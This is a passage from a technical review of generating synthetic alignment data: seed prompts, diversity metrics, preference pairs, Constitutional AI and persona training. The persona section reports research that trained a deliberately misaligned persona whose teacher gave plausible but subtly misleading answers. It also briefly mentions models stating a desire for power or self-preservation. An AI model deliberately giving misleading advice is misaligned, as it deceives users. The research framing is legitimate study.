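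The number of items per request makes a large difference to how varied the output is. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) generated software requirements either one or twenty at a time. Asking for twenty lowered the average similarity between items by 22–28%. A generator writing a list has the earlier items in its context and can avoid repeating them, whereas separate requests can each return the same likely output.

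Without seeds, the problem is worse. Singh, Djurisic and colleagues gave current models only a description of the medical questions and answers they wanted (*Invent a Dataset*, 2026). Diversity fell almost to zero for every model when each request asked for one item, and it was highest when each request asked for as many items as would fit. The researchers work for Adaption, which sells a competing generator, and they compared these strategies on only one dataset, but the direction of their result agrees with the earlier study. A pipeline that requests one item at a time needs another way to vary its prompts, such as changing the demonstrations.

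Singh and colleagues also found that requirements for tone and format, such as multiple-choice answers, reduced diversity by 15–22% for all the outside models. Part of this drop may come from the diversity measure, since texts in the same format look more alike even when their subjects differ.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has been through pretraining but not alignment training. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) explains that it produces more varied text than an instruction-tuned model but is harder to direct. *BARE* uses both kinds of model. A base model sees the seed examples and drafts new items, then an instruction-tuned model corrects errors in each draft and makes it usable. The variety comes mainly from the base model's drafts.

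The main test in *BARE* used three seed examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. It compared training data from base models alone, from instruction-tuned models alone, and from the two in sequence. Llama 3.2 1B, the model being trained, scored 21.8% before training. After training on data from a 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, it scored 17.8% in one of the paper's tables and 22.4% in another, so this data either did harm or barely helped. *BARE* reports that data from the two in sequence gave a 101% improvement over data from an instruction-tuned model alone. If that is measured from 17.8%, the score was about 36%. Measured from 22.4%, the same score would still be a large improvement, at 60%.

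The advantage depends on having very few seeds. *BARE* also tested seed sets of 3 to 3,000 examples, drawing three for each prompt, and the methods gave similar results once the set had about 100 seeds or more. With only three seeds, every prompt contains the same demonstrations, so all the variety has to come from the generator. With a larger set, much of the variety comes from drawing different seeds for each prompt, so a developer who can write a hundred good examples may not need a base model.

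Mathematics is also a favourable case because the refining model can check a draft's reasoning. A base model's draft about a moral dilemma might contain assumptions that are neither errors nor obviously out of place, so a refiner could easily leave them in.

### The same seeds in different generators

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, built AgoraBench to compare generators under equal conditions. In the part closest to Self-Instruct, six instruction-tuned models received the same seeds and prompt, and each wrote 10,000 new items per subject. There were 14,856 seeds for mathematics, 874 for code and 503 for general instructions. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and calculated the performance gap recovered:

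PGR = 100 × (score after training − base score) / (reference score − base score)

The reference is Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, so 100 would mean training on the synthetic data worked as well as Meta's much longer training.

| Generator | Mathematics | Code | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6 | 73.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 41.9 | 18.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.9 | 23.4 | 40.1 |
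| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.4 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.6 | 58.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 55.7 | 6.2 |

For code, identical seeds gave results from 12.6 to 73.6 across the six models. Llama 8B was the weakest at programming but produced better programming data than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the largest Llama. The models are now old, but the lack of a simple ranking is still informative.

Differences in instruction diversity don't explain this, because average diversity was nearly the same for all six generators, between 0.39 and 0.41. That suggests the shared seeds and prompt largely determined it. Difficulty varied more. A model acting as judge rated Claude's coding tasks at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.4 to 3.5 for the others. Tasks that hard may have been less useful to a small model, but Kim and colleagues found no single property that predicted the results, and a combination of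 several explained only about a third of the variation.

They also changed the prompt. Recovery was about 4 points lower on average with a prompt written in under ten minutes than with one refined over more than two hours. Requiring output in JSON, a structured data format, lowered recovery by 4.5 points. In the coding test, it cut GPT-4o mini's result from 41.9 to 20.5. Developers like JSON because software can read it easily, but they could have the generator write plain text and convert it to JSON afterwards.

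### Using several generators

If each generator has its own habits, mixing several might dilute them. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, using human-written prompts from the Dolly dataset. One Llama model answered all the prompts for the first dataset, four models of similar size shared them for the second, and the third kept the human answers. Because all three used the same prompts, the experiment isolates the source of the answers, but it doesn't show what several generators would do when inventing tasks.

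After training Llama models on each dataset, Schaffelder and Gatt measured the perplexity of their outputs:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_t)

Here p_t is the probability that the original, untrained Llama assigns to word t of an n-word text. A perplexity of 1 means the text was completely predictable, and higher values mean less typical output.

| Model trained | Size of the generators | One generator | Four generators | Human answers |
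|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 1.26 | 1.38 | 2.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Small | 1.27 | 1.38 | 2.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Medium | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Large | 1.17 | 1.42 | 2.41 |

Four generators consistently gave less predictable output than one, but they closed only 8% to 20% of the gap to human data. Models trained on the four generators' answers also predicted unseen human text better. This second result matters more because high perplexity can also be a sign of bad writing.

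The comparison is limited because the single generator was always a Llama, and in two of the four rows it was the model being trained. Some of the benefit of mixing generators may therefore come from learning from a different model, which one non-Llama generator could also have provided. Mixing generators also doesn't remove the need for care about safety, since both human and synthetic training data could weaken the models' safeguards.

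Researchers disagree about how much generators differ. Some argue that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", giving strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for this. They leave open whether the effect is real, but they found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. A developer can therefore try varied prompts before paying for more generators.

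### Replacing written examples with documents

Documents can supply the variety that a small seed set lacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with 3,200 human-written instructions and answers and 502,000 passages from the web. They trained one model on the seed pairs to write an instruction for a given answer, then used it to write instructions for the passages. A second model, trained on the seeds to answer instructions, rated the resulting pairs. The strictest selection kept 41,821 of them, or 8%. Adding more unselected pairs to the training data didn't improve the resulting model.

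The seeds here shape the model that writes the instructions and the one that filters the pairs, but they never appear as demonstrations. The answers come from the web, and those selected averaged 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 in the seeds, so the extra length came from the web text and the filter. Prejudices in the web text can enter the data the same way. Li and colleagues found that training improved their model's recognition of biased statements overall, though not for gender, and they caution that this doesn't make its own answers less biased.

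Web text often makes a poor answer. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a generator rework it in two ways. In one, the generator wrote a request to edit the document, such as summarizing it in a certain style, and then carried out the request. In the other, it inferred a question that the document could answer, wrote an answer, and revised the answer using the document. Neither way needs seed examples. Models trained on the resulting data averaged 28.2 on four instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 13.7 for a version of backtranslation that used the same generator and documents. But because the generator writes the answers, they have its style instead of the web's.

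The choice of documents acts much like w, which is how often a pipeline uses each set of seeds. When Jiang and colleagues added medical documents to an equal mix of general, mathematical and programming ones, the score on a medical exam benchmark rose from 46.8 to 50.0. They then added financial documents, and the score fell to 45.6, lower than it was without medical documents. Differences of a few points in this experiment are therefore weak evidence for any particular mix.

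Rewriting existing text preserves more of its variety than generating text from scratch. In *Generative Data Refinement*, a model rewrote real conversations one by one to remove toxic content. The result was slightly more diverse than the original data and much more diverse than fully synthetic conversations. Giving the generator only a document's opening constrains it less, although the model's continuation tends to stay closer to the opening than a human's would.

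### Personas, topics and no seeds at all

Jiang and colleagues had a model infer an author's persona from each document, then used that persona to generate the instruction. Removing this step lowered the average instruction-following score only from 28.4 to 28.3, probably because the documents already varied the prompts. Personas may have a larger effect in a pipeline without documents, where they are the only thing that changes between requests. The skew in the data then depends on the list of personas and on the generator's stereotypes about how such people talk.

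Topic lists work similarly. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that generating by topic increased variety and often improved the trained models. Some developers extend the list into a topic tree by having a model split each topic into narrower ones. Splitting ten topics into ten each, and then splitting each of those into ten, gives 1,000 narrow topics, but leaving out one of the original ten removes 100 of them. If a model also writes the top level, the tree is likely to favour common subjects, as a model did when it chose everyday concepts without seeds.

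In *Magpie*, the generator writes user requests from an empty prompt, so what it has learned about the requests users make takes the place of seeds. The resulting requests can still be varied. On a diversity scale used by Jiang and colleagues, they scored 0.92, close to the 0.93 for real users' requests in the WildChat dataset. But a varied dataset can lack whole kinds of request, and an empty prompt gives the developer no way to ask for them. Results also depend on the model that writes the answers. When GPT-4o mini answered Magpie's requests instead of Llama 3 70B, the average benchmark score rose from 24.2 to 30.0.

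### Settings and their expected effects

| Setting | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per prompt | Mostly paraphrases | Lee and colleagues: direct test, but with an older model trained for the task |
| Several varied demonstrations | New items within the range shown | Lee and colleagues; *ProGen* found no steady gain beyond eight |
| Changed order | Later demonstrations may have more influence | *In-context Example Selection with Influences* and *SMMILE*: tests of answering only |
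| New demonstrations for each prompt | One seed's quirks spread less | Indirect: Honovich and colleagues mixed five sets; *BARE* varied the number of seeds |
| Higher temperature | More variety, weaker resemblance to real data | *SynAE* and *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*; little effect on training |
| Many items per request | Less repetition | *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*; Singh and colleagues, a vendor's test |
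| Strict output format | Less variety and less useful data | Singh and colleagues for variety; Kim and colleagues for training |
| Base model drafts, tuned model refines | More variety when seeds are very few | *BARE*: strong gain in mathematics, fading near 100 seeds |
| Several generators | Somewhat less predictable output | Schaffelder and Gatt: small effect, tested on answers only |
| Documents as seeds | Subjects follow the documents; style follows whoever writes the answers | Li and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues |
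| Personas added to documents | Little change | Jiang and colleagues: one comparison |
| No seeds | Generator's expectations decide the mix | Jiang and colleagues measured variety, not coverage |

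## Checking whether the generated data has lost variety

Diversity collapse is a loss of variety in generated data or in the outputs of a model trained on them. Developers use numerical measures to check for it, because nobody can read 50,000 generated items closely enough to judge how varied they are. The measures respond to different kinds of repetition, so a dataset can score well on one and still be repetitive in a way that another would detect.

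### Comparing words

ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score in Self-Instruct's filter, is

2L / (m + n)

where m and n are the lengths of the two instructions in words, and L is the length of their longest shared sequence. "Translate the sentence into French" and "Translate the sentence into German" have five words each and share the first four, so they score 8/10, or 0.8. That is above the limit of 0.7, and the filter rejects the second one. "Write a short poem about the ocean" has seven words and "Compose brief verses on the sea" has six, but they share only "the". They score 2/13, or about 0.15, so both stay.

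The filter discarded a request that requires knowledge of another language and kept two that ask for nearly the same thing. If a generator wrote the translation request for forty languages in the same words, the filter would keep only the first.

Raising the limit helps with only one of these errors. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a limit of 0.7 removes about half of all generated instructions, while 0.85 removes about 20%. The request for German would pass at 0.85, but no limit a developer would choose removes the second poem. *SeRL* (2025), which trains a model on problems the model writes itself, still kept the limit at 0.7.

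Other word-based measures score a whole dataset. One is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. The two translation requests contain eight two-word sequences, five of them different, for a score of 0.63. The two poem requests contain eleven, all different, for the maximum score of 1. Distinct-n tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so it is only useful for comparing datasets of similar size.

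Counting pairs of main verb and object, as Roy and colleagues did with their three generators, more closely reflects the kind of task requested. But when Wang and colleagues applied this method to Self-Instruct, their software found such a pair in only 26,559 of the 52,445 instructions. The count therefore leaves out nearly half of the instructions, including many questions and more complex sentences.

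### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The most common embedding measure is the average distance between all pairs of items:

[2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

Here n is the number of items, e_i is the embedding of item i, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A good embedding model should place the two poem requests close together, but no word-based score treats them as similar.

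Averaging over pairs can hide repetition, however. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) drew datasets of 10,000 instructions from one large pool and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. Some of the datasets held only 100 different instructions, repeated to reach 10,000. These had an average distance of 0.634, the same as random samples from the pool, yet the models trained on them did far worse. Each instruction has 99 copies among the 9,999 other items, so only about 1% of pairs have a distance of zero, and the remaining 99% determine the average.

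Yang and colleagues correlated each measure with the trained models' scores on two chat benchmarks, across 53 datasets for Llama and 25 for Qwen. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

| Measure | What it captures | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Share of words that are different | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Pairwise distance | Average difference in meaning | 0.76 | 0.51 |
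| Vendi score | Effective number of dissimilar items | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | Spread of items around the centres of their groups | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| NovelSum | Difference in meaning, mostly from near neighbours | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The researchers designed their own measure, NovelSum, after seeing where the other measures failed on the Llama datasets. It gives more weight to an item's nearest neighbours, which exposes copies, and it adjusts for subjects such as mathematics, where similar-looking texts can still teach different things. Its settings matter a great deal. Without the extra weight for neighbours, the correlation for Llama falls from 0.97 to 0.55. The correlation is therefore likely to be lower than 0.97 on a new kind of data.

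A single score also mixes several properties. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them. Variety is the number of categories in the data, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. A dataset with fifty topics has more variety than one with ten, but its balance is poor if most items concern one topic, and its disparity is low if all fifty topics are about cooking.

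Su and colleagues built series of five datasets, changing only one of these properties in each series, then checked whether 21 measures put the datasets in the right order. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but its agreement with the true order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia, and the researchers advise against using it. Graph entropy, which they calculate from a network linking the items, did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88. No measure responded to just one property, so a developer can't tell from a falling score whether the data have lost topics or merely become lopsided.

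The choice of embedding model can also change how well a measure works. Average distance measured both variety and balance poorly with one model, but measured balance well with another. An embedding model trained to recognise writing style could not detect differences in subject. The tests used single English sentences, so the ranking of measures may differ for long instructions or conversations.

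### Letting a model count the groups

A language model can sort items into groups without using embeddings. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, had a model read samples from a dataset and draw up criteria for telling them apart. The model then sorted ten random items at a time into clusters and checked whether its reasons for each cluster held up. The score averages the results of N draws:

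D = (1/N) Σ C_i / S_i

C_i is the number of clusters in draw i, and S_i is the number of items per cluster. Ten items that form five pairs score 5/2, or 2.5, while ten items with nothing in common score 10/1, or 10. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 draws.

This method can pick up differences in tone or intended audience, which matter for value data and which an embedding may not separate clearly. But small draws miss repetition that is spread thinly across a dataset. If a dataset contains ten copies each of 1,000 items, only about 4% of draws contain a repeat. The model also chooses the criteria and may leave out the distinction the developer cares about.

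Scores like these describe only the items in the dataset, so developers have to check separately for missing kinds of requests, for example by using a model's internal features.

### Richer items, poorer dataset

Measuring variety within single items can give the opposite answer to measuring it across the whole dataset. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Eye*, studied datasets made by having a model rewrite the Alpaca instructions into harder or more detailed ones. They calculated MTLD, which is roughly the average number of words in a stretch of text before repetition pushes the share of different words below a fixed level, first for each instruction separately and then for all the instructions joined into one text.

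| Dataset | Average for single instructions | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, the source | 36.1 | 92.9 |
| Evol-Instruct, an earlier expansion | 65.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 with fixed prompts | 68.1 | 87.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with fixed prompts | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4 with Global Eye | 73.8 | 190.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with Global Eye | 76.9 | 97.1 |

Expanding instructions with fixed prompts made the vocabulary of individual instructions much richer but the vocabulary of the whole dataset poorer. A developer who read a few dozen expanded items would see only the improvement.

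Lu and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the prompts. Expansion methods typically use fewer than ten prompts to generate more than 50,000 instructions, and each prompt tends to produce the same words repeatedly. They support this with a proof that word frequencies stabilise when the prompts never change. The proof adds little, because frequencies stabilise under any unchanging process, including one that produces varied text. Their comparison of seven prompts is better evidence. Six asked for extra conditions or difficulty, which the model tended to phrase with words such as "ensure" and "provide", and all six produced heavily skewed vocabulary. The seventh asked for a new instruction that complemented the original, and its vocabulary was not heavily skewed. What a prompt asks for therefore seems to matter, as well as how often a pipeline reuses it.

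The remedy, also called Global Eye, keeps changing the prompts. After every 500 expansions, the pipeline counts the verbs and nouns in the new instructions. It then prompts the generator to avoid the four most frequent in the whole expanded dataset and the four most frequent in the latest batch. Words in both groups are listed first, because the ban works best on words near the start of the list. When the list had more than about eight words, the ban had little effect on the later ones.

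Lu and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to generate data from the same pipeline with and without the word ban, then trained models on each dataset. On AlpacaEval, the ban raised the score from 73.8 to 79.2 for Llama 2 13B and from 69.2 to 76.3 for Llama 3 8B. Both models also improved on the other four benchmarks. The paper's best results came from data written by GPT-4, but the paper has no GPT-4 run without the ban, so those results don't separate the effect of the method from that of a stronger generator.

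The gains seem to conflict with the negative correlations that Yang and colleagues found for vocabulary. One likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues compared datasets that differed in many ways, whereas Lu and colleagues changed one step of a single pipeline. Vocabulary may be a useful warning sign when comparing two versions of the same pipeline, but a poor guide to which of two unrelated datasets is better. A generator can also raise the vocabulary score without writing a new kind of request, for example by replacing "ensure" with "guarantee".

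### Effects on the trained model

Chen and colleagues were among the first to test the link between data variety and model performance at scale. They extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia, had models write texts about them, and trained small language models (350 million and 1.4 billion parameters) from scratch on mixtures of real and synthetic text. Models trained on datasets with higher cluster scores did better on multiple-choice tests, both after pretraining and after fine-tuning. More topics usually raised the score, while too many texts per topic added repetition and lowered performance.

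This is indirect evidence about alignment data, because the synthetic text went into pretraining and every model then had the same fine-tuning data. Some of the more varied datasets also came from stronger generators, so better writing may explain part of the improvement.

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* tested the effect of variety by fine-tuning models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. It created seven levels of variety for two tasks, answering questions about long documents and completing short stories. For questions, it lowered variety by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For stories, it changed the number of topics. More variety generally reduced the models' errors on real test data.

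But variety could not make up for how much the generated stories differed from the human ones. Models trained on human stories did better, even though the generated stories were more varied. The generated stories differed in length from the human ones, and on a statistical measure of distance where 0 means identical distributions, the two sets were 2.5 to 3.0 apart, compared with about 0.01 for questions. This distance tended to grow with variety, so some of the added variety came from stories unlike any in the test. A rising diversity score can therefore mean that a generator is drifting away from its seeds.

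A model can also be more varied than the people it is meant to resemble. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

C = Σ p_a²

Here p_a is the probability of answer a. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers, C is 0.38, the same as for 2.6 equally likely answers. If a model splits 80%, 15% and 5% over those answers, C is 0.67, the same as for 1.5 equally likely answers.

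Researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's responses to three social surveys. Before training, three of the models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and training made them less varied. Fine-tuning of this kind moves a model towards the variety in its training data, whether that is more or less than the model had before, so a developer who trains on a narrow generated dataset should expect a narrow model.

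Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output diversity through the full training process of Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released the training data and the model from each stage. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two teacher models, and the Instruct line learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning.

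Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning on average. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, two teachers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, many sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
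| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The same sequence of methods removed variety at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute largely to the composition of the data. They also ruled out the explanation that a model's final answers become more alike because it writes out its reasoning. Stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered did not restore the lost variety.

The evidence that the data explain the difference between the two lines is still incomplete. Nobody trained two models that differed only in the number of teachers, and the Instruct line started from the already fine-tuned Think model. Broader data seem to delay the loss of variety and make the first drop smaller, but the two lines ended with nearly the same variety.

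The losses did not show up in the wording. On a story-writing task, the Think line's distinct-n score, which measures variety in word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model was telling similar stories in different words, and a developer who relied on distinct-n would have concluded that training had made it more creative. Karouzos and colleagues measured meaning with the average distance that Su and colleagues advise against, but the Vendi score also fell, from about 3.4 effectively different answers out of 16 to about 1.8.

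The Think line lost the most variety on questions about contested subjects (78%) and questions that invite common misconceptions (79%). The loss on contested subjects is especially worrying for alignment data, because a model may end up giving one view where reasonable people hold several. The measures can't show which views were lost, and a model could keep a high score by varying its arguments for a single position.

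### Where narrower data do no harm

Some loss of variety is the removal of mistakes. For six tasks where software can check the result, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the missing variety had been among incorrect answers. For mathematics, 57–64% of the loss remained, and for instructions with strict formatting rules, 83% did, so on these tasks the models had also stopped producing some correct answers.

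The RL-Zero models show that keeping the variety can mean weaker performance. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Their stories were as varied as the base model's but no better, whereas a judge model chose the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Small models and small projects may also do better with less variety. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, the 124-million-parameter model got worse at answering questions as its training data became more varied, probably because it already struggled with long documents. When the researchers added generated questions to about 2,000 real ones, the less varied sets helped more, particularly for the one-billion-parameter model.

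Variety deserves more effort when the task is broad. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that choosing fine-tuning examples for coverage worked better than choosing them for difficulty, which is a reason for caution about rules that favour difficult seeds, such as those of Du and colleagues. The advantage appeared only with data from several subjects. Within a single subject, a random sample covered the material about as well as a careful selection. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from earlier work that quality mostly improves performance on tasks like those in the training data, while diversity mostly helps with unfamiliar ones. The two often conflict, since a strict quality filter tends to keep typical items and a varied generator makes more mistakes.

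In alignment data, prompts and answers can need different amounts of variety. A developer who wants a model to refuse to help with a poisoning needs the request in many forms, from a blunt question to a scene in a novel, but the decision to refuse should stay the same. A low score for answer variety is therefore appropriate in this case, but it would be a fault in advice about a family quarrel. Scoring prompts and answers separately for each kind of request prevents high variety in one part of the data from hiding a lack of it in another.

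The conflict between variety and quality can also be reduced. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) collected answers from a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and had the tuned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style. They removed unsafe and poor answers, paired the remaining answers that had similar quality scores, and marked the more unusual answer in each pair as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average number of distinct answers in repeated samples from 2.6 to 6.0 for Qwen3 4B, 5.6 to 7.4 for Olmo 3 7B, and 5.2 to 7.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary DPO, in which the higher-scoring answer is marked as better, left this number unchanged for Qwen and lowered it for the other two.

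All three models also complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before. But Llama's accuracy on instructions with checkable requirements fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's score in multi-turn conversation fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10. In a small check, human readers found that 30% of Qwen's rewritten answers had lost the subject of the original, and so had lost the variety the base model was meant to supply.

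## Building preference, safety and character data from seeds

A preference dataset needs prompts, candidate answers, and a way of deciding which answer is better. Developers can seed all three. They can expand a few handwritten prompts into thousands, guide the model that writes the answers with a description or worked examples, and guide the judge (the model that compares the answers) with written principles or labelled examples.

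### One prompt from seed to training pair

Suppose a developer writes a seed prompt about caring for an elderly relative, and the generator turns it into "My mother has dementia and won't take her pills. Can I hide them in her food?" A model writes two answers. One explains how to crush the tablets into yoghurt. The other warns that some tablets are unsafe to crush and suggests talking to the pharmacist and her doctor first. The judge compares both answers against a principle about being helpful and careful, and chooses the second.

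Each step can go wrong. If both answers recommend crushing the tablets, the judge can only pick the better-written one, which is still bad advice. If the principles mention only harm, the judge may prefer a flat refusal, which leaves the carer without help. If no seed concerns carers and the generator never writes such a prompt, the data will contain no comparison for this kind of case.

A good judge can't fix that last problem, because the DPO loss has one term for each preference pair. The judge can correct which answer a term treats as better, but it can't add a term for a missing prompt, so the model gets no direct training signal on questions from carers.

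It may still get an indirect one, because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training generalises far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning and mostly affects style. A gentle tone learned from other prompts could well carry over to answers for carers, but a judgement about when it's acceptable to give someone medicine without their knowledge is less likely to.

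### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) set the pattern for much later work by replacing human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements. People still wrote 23% of its 182,831 red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model that was shown examples wrote the other 140,335.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt. It then criticised its answer according to a written principle and revised it, repeating this four times. Each revision used a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app, but after revision it advised against the idea. Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, together with answers to 135,296 ordinary human-written requests.

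In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. A judge model compared them using a randomly chosen principle and gave the probability that each was the less harmful one. Its prompt also included worked examples of the labelling task, which served as another set of seeds. These judgements and human labels for helpfulness were used to train a preference model, which then guided reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used the earlier prompts plus 491,142 new red-team prompts and 474,300 new ordinary ones, all model-generated, so people had written only 6% of the red-team prompts used at this stage.

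Crowdworkers rated the resulting models much more harmless than those from the first stage. But every reinforcement learning run used the same prompts, so we can't tell from the results how much the human-written prompts mattered. The researchers did vary the number of principles, which had no clear effect on how harmless the revised answers were. They expected more principles to make the answers more varied but didn't measure this.

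The wording of the principles seemed to matter more. Models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction appeared to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading the answers. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) later used feedback based only on written principles to address subtler problems, such as a model stating a desire for power or self-preservation.

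Documents can replace the handwritten principles. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, divided IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines into 78 passages. A large model discarded passages that didn't express values. For each remaining passage, it wrote questions, each with one answer faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. The method always treats the faithful answer as better, so it needs no separate judge. It produced 164,000 items, an average of at least 2,100 for each passage used.

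Training on the preference pairs with DPO added little to what the model had already learned from ordinary question-and-answer data. After fine-tuning on that data, the model won 60.3% of comparisons against the other methods, and DPO raised this to 61.5%, well within the margin of error. With the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the document, the win rate fell from 64.9% to 64.0% after DPO. This may be because an answer written to contradict a document is often easy to recognise as wrong, so the model learns little from rejecting it.

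### Character from written assertions

Maiya and colleagues applied the constitutional approach to character. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, and deliberately misaligned ones. About ten first-person assertions defined each persona. The researchers wrote five prompts by hand for each assertion, and Llama 3.3 70B generated 45 more using those five as demonstrations. Each persona therefore had about 50 handwritten prompts in a total of about 500.

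This resembles lookalike expansion, since every new prompt had to suit the same assertion, but the subjects vary widely. Many prompts have no obvious connection with the persona, such as "Explain entropy simply" for the apologetic persona and "Hey" for the impulsive one. These are useful because a character should also show in ordinary conversation. The researchers added general prompts from LIMA, an existing instruction dataset, for every persona.

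A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers. Its instructions contained all the persona's assertions, and its private reasoning had to begin with a sentence about wanting to express them. The small student model wrote the rejected answers without seeing the assertions. The researchers removed the teacher's instructions and reasoning from the data before training the student with DPO.

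No judge checks these pairs, and the two answers differ in more than character. GLM's answers may be longer than Llama's, use different words or include different facts, and DPO rewards all of these differences. A developer who wants to isolate the trait could have the same model write both answers, one with the assertions and one without.

The teacher is given every assertion with every prompt, so an assertion can affect answers to prompts that weren't written to elicit it. One of the misaligned persona's assertions was about giving plausible but misleading advice. The teacher also followed it on LIMA's factual questions, and gave many subtly wrong answers. After training with this persona, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, compared with a fall to 65.3% with the loving persona.

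Next, each student wrote 12,000 transcripts for its own further training. It wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. The other 2,000 transcripts were ten-turn conversations between two copies of the student. In half of these, the copies could discuss anything, and in the rest they were invited to reflect on themselves. The conversations had much more varied prose than the responses to the ten prompts, and the researchers found that including them made the models' later writing less repetitive. The idea for this stage came partly from evidence that a model can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data.

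Training on the transcripts made the characters more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, and the trained model was then asked to say more. A classifier tried to recognise the persona from the continuation. For Llama, it scored 0.79 out of 1 after DPO alone and 0.95 after training on the transcripts as well. The other two models improved similarly. But the second version trained on about 8 million more tokens (words or pieces of words), so some of the gain may come from additional training of any kind. The transcripts also strengthened verbal habits. A persona devoted to human flourishing added more remarks like "As someone who cares about your health and wellbeing", which resemble the stock phrases in *Constitutional AI*.

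To measure character more broadly, Maiya and colleagues offered a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The model had to adopt one without saying which, then answer a real user's request from the WildChat dataset. GLM judged which of the two traits the answer showed. From 25,000 answers, the researchers calculated each trait's Elo score, a chess rating that in this case rises when GLM picks the trait and falls when it picks the other one.

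Training strengthened the traits that the assertions described and weakened opposing ones, even though the assertions mostly described only the desired traits. It also made the three models more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving persona.

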